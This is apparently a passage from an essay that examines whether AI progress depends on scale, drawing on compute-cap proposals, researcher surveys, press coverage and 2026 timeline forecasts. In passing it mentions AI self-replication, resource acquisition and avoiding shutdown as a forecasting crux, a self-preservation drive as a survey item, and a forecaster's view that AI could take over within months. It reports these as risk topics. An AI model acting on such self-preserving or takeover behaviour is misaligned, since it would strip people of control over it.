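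Someone else defended the plan's focus on data centres by saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find a paradigm that doesn't depend on it. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the figure describes two changes to how people train language models and can't show how likely anyone is to find a completely different kind of algorithm.

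One contributor to the project preferred a variant called Plan A*, in which governments severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance at whatever pace that allows. The contributor guessed that in many cases this alone would provide 15 to 30 more years. Plan A* fits the evidence on scale-dependence better than Plan A does. It also goes further than a cap on single training runs, which would still let companies use all their chips for smaller experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where experiments are the only bottleneck, freezing the compute available for experiments would gradually stop algorithmic progress.

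### Gains that may not need larger runs

The evidence for scale-dependence comes from pretraining, and Forethought admits that parts of its argument assume, without proof, that post-training gains also depend on scale. If those gains are available at any scale, a cap will become less effective sooner than Forethought expects. The same is true of better data, which companies can buy without enlarging their training runs.

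*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways to make models more capable with little or no extra training compute. Developers can let a model think for longer when it answers, train a small model on a large one's outputs, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so 1% would be 4 × 10^22, well within the draft treaty's limit for older models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite restrictions on its developer's hardware, as evidence that chip controls wouldn't stop progress.

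The draft treaty closes some of these gaps, because its list of approved methods covers selecting and generating data as well as algorithms. But the list applies only to runs above 10^22 operations and leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the trend towards models thinking for longer may be an early sign that large training runs are becoming less essential, and that their plan could fail if governments adopt it too late. If post-training and data improve quickly at fixed compute, the case for restricting research is about as strong as they thought, whatever happened in pretraining.

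### Byrnes's doubts about both kinds of limit

Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like system would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the draft's cap. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in about two weeks. The draft would require approval for the run, but it lets a cluster of that size operate outside any monitored facility. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that it is probably better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run, but only marginally.

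He would like AGI to come later, and he thinks the research that leads to it consists mostly of people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. He thinks regulation of this research is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries about campaigns against language models, because researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. In his experience, nearly everyone doing this work already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "robustness" or "controllability".

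If Byrnes is right, the draft's restrictions on research matter much more than its cap on compute, and they are also the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues wrote them broadly enough to cover brain-inspired AI, but officials would have to find people who need no data centre and whose work looks like ordinary academic science. A cap without such restrictions could make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues fear that a treaty covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI, and a cap on compute gives them a similar reason to look for methods that stay under the limit.

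## What surveys and forecasts show

Most AI researchers surveyed about scaling doubt that it will lead to general AI. Their answers show what they think of present methods, but not when they expect general AI or how dangerous they think it would be. Surveys that put several of these questions to the same people are rarer and more useful.

### The AAAI question

The best-known result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society that surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The society asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to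 succeed.

The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because the survey let people choose which of its 17 topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered the question. Random error would then be only five to seven percentage points, but people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the topic.

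Survey results also depend on where respondents work. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies scaling them up. A mostly academic sample will therefore lean towards doubt, and a sample of company staff would lean towards optimism.

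A "no" to the AAAI question fits both the weak version and the new-paradigm view. Demis Hassabis and Steven Byrnes could both have answered no, like the 76%, yet Hassabis expects AGI within a few years and Byrnes thinks catastrophe is very likely. The answer also depends on what "current approaches" includes. AAAI published its results six months after the first reasoning model came out. Someone who said no because text prediction couldn't produce reasoning might now think that reinforcement learning was the missing idea.

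The doubters may think that what is missing is symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought such techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told IBM's magazine in Brodsky's *Beyond big models* that she expects AGI, if anyone achieves it, to combine neural networks with structured reasoning.

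That is a weak version if the neural network remains the core of the system, and closer to a new paradigm if it becomes a minor part. This distinction was already hard to draw and has become harder. Claude is a neural network, but it wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean, a symbolic program. Some of the 61.8% might count this as the combination they had in mind, while others might say the network did all the reasoning.

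### What the press made of it

Some news reports turned this result into a judgement on AGI itself. In *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, Ticong (2025) reports in the headline that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". Ticong adds in the article that they meant AGI built with existing technology, but then discusses what investors stand to lose if AGI proves unrealistic. Someone who thinks present methods need one more idea could still think the money well spent, because the improved method may run in the same data centres. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrows the question to large language models, although AAAI had asked about all current approaches. Landymore also uses "dead end" in a headline.

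A New York Times article, summarised in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, argues that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. It reports that many scientists think AGI requires a new idea. The article says this idea "could arrive tomorrow", but the industry would then need years to develop it. This reasoning is better than the headline suggests, since the conclusion depends on how long development takes. The AAAI result provides no evidence about development time.

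I found no comparable leap about danger in these accounts, though Barfield's comes close to inviting one.

Barfield presents the survey alongside German AI researcher Kristian Kersting's suspicion that companies exaggerate the dangers of AGI to attract attention. Barfield doesn't say that doubting scaling means doubting the danger, though a reader could easily conclude this, and also quotes O hEigeartaigh's view that AGI would deserve serious planning even if it came much later than the companies expect.

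### Do people who doubt scaling worry less?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about the methods that could produce AGI, how far away it is, and how dangerous it is. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce it. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

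| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers had the most confidence in present methods and were also the most worried. This fits the idea that people who doubt scaling see less to fear, but the evidence is weak. The group probably had only seven people, because all nine averages that Field gives for it match what seven people's answers could produce. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme, and only about a tenth of all the people Field contacted replied. Safety researchers also differ from the others in much more than their opinion of scaling.

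Other beliefs seem to matter more than beliefs about existing paradigms. Field's map of the strongest correlations among the answers doesn't include the statement about existing paradigms. The statements on the map concern whether AI will be a tool without goals of its own, whether people can always switch it off, and whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone who accepts either version of the scaling hypothesis can hold any of these beliefs.

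Two experts' written answers differ on whether doubts about current AI methods are a reply to warnings of catastrophe. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The other thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models, which implies that doubts about current methods don't answer the warnings.

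### Agreement on arrival, disagreement on catastrophe

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed the question for months, but their forecasts hardly changed.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as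 extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

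The groups agreed almost exactly on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. A ratio of medians isn't strictly a conditional probability, but the difference between the groups is far too large for that to matter. Nearly all of the disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 was therefore about what would happen once such AI existed, or how soon afterwards.

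Timelines in a broader sense still mattered. The groups' dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. So a survey that asks only when human-level AI will arrive can miss the timeline people disagree about most.

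One sceptic in the study doubted that progress on current architectures would lead to general intelligence, and one concerned participant thought that extrapolating compute trends led to dramatic conclusions. But the study's main findings don't include scaling as a separate source of disagreement, or an estimate of how much of the gap between the groups it explains.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about catastrophe. Participants and staff proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about,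 was not a strong crux.

One reason is that someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%. Participants were also chosen because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common each combination of beliefs is. It also took place just after the release of GPT-4, before anyone had seen a reasoning model.

### The forecasts of 2026

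The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough to show what changes them. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI automating coding in 2027. By December, progress looked slower than in the scenario, and the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 up to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

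Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model behind these dates sets a level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives. They first estimated that level from METR's time horizons, but doubted whether any particular task length corresponded to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Going from 1.5 times to 5 times as fast therefore takes three doublings, because u − 1 rises from 0.5 to 4.

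Like Davidson's compute-centric model, this one resembles the strong version of the hypothesis. It can represent a missing idea only as a higher threshold. The forecast could still be right under the weak version if present methods are good enough to automate research, because the automated researchers could then look for the missing idea.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

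The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8). The same calculation on METR's range would give 1.2 to 2.4. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been less than 4%.

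When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on information about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also hasn't worked out why its earlier model was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, long the leading defender of gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

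Dwarkesh Patel changed position in the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2025, Patel had held a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, in which the main thing AI lacked was the ability to learn on the job. The new timeline is consistent with believing either that AI can do without this ability or that somebody will soon find a way to provide it.

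Others expect a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, but his median date for full automation was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports even later dates, conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

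| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
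| Experts, April–May | The same | Median 2050 |

Differences in wording can't explain the whole spread, because the AI Futures Project's milestone is about as demanding as the panel's. Timing may explain some of it, since the panel answered before the autumn proofs and the METR report. A late date doesn't show what a forecaster believes about scaling. Someone who holds the strong version but expects compute growth to slow could give Erdil's median, and so could someone who thinks progress requires a new idea. A panel's median combines answers from people with different views, so it doesn't represent any single view of scaling.

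The people who changed their minds in November did so because of what AI had achieved and how fast it was speeding up research. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale and how much from new methods. The changes of mind also weren't independent. Mowshowitz points out that many people were reacting to the same METR report, and thinks they should have believed the companies' accounts months earlier. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their peers would change their minds.

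### Two questions that would separate the views

Surveys and forecasts can show what people believe and which beliefs go together. They can't show which version is true, but better questions would at least reveal how many people hold each one. A survey could take a single milestone, such as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and ask:

1. Suppose developers keep enlarging present methods and making them cheaper, as far as money allows, but nobody finds a fundamentally new one. How likely is the milestone by 2040?
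2. Suppose researchers remain free to find new methods, but no training run ever uses more compute than today's largest. How likely is the milestone by 2040?

| View | Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version | High | High or low |
| Weak version | Low | Low |
| New-paradigm view | Low | High |

The AAAI question resembles the first of these, but it has no date, spending limit or definition of what counts as new. A believer in the strong version might answer the second question either way, depending on how much cheaper they expect present methods to become. Someone who thinks the milestone is far off would give low answers to both questions, as would a believer in the weak version. To tell them apart, the survey would also need the ordinary question about when the milestone will arrive if both compute and methods keep improving. If the survey also asked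 for the probability of catastrophe in each case, given that the milestone is reached, researchers could see whether people who expect a new paradigm usually fear it as much as Byrnes does.
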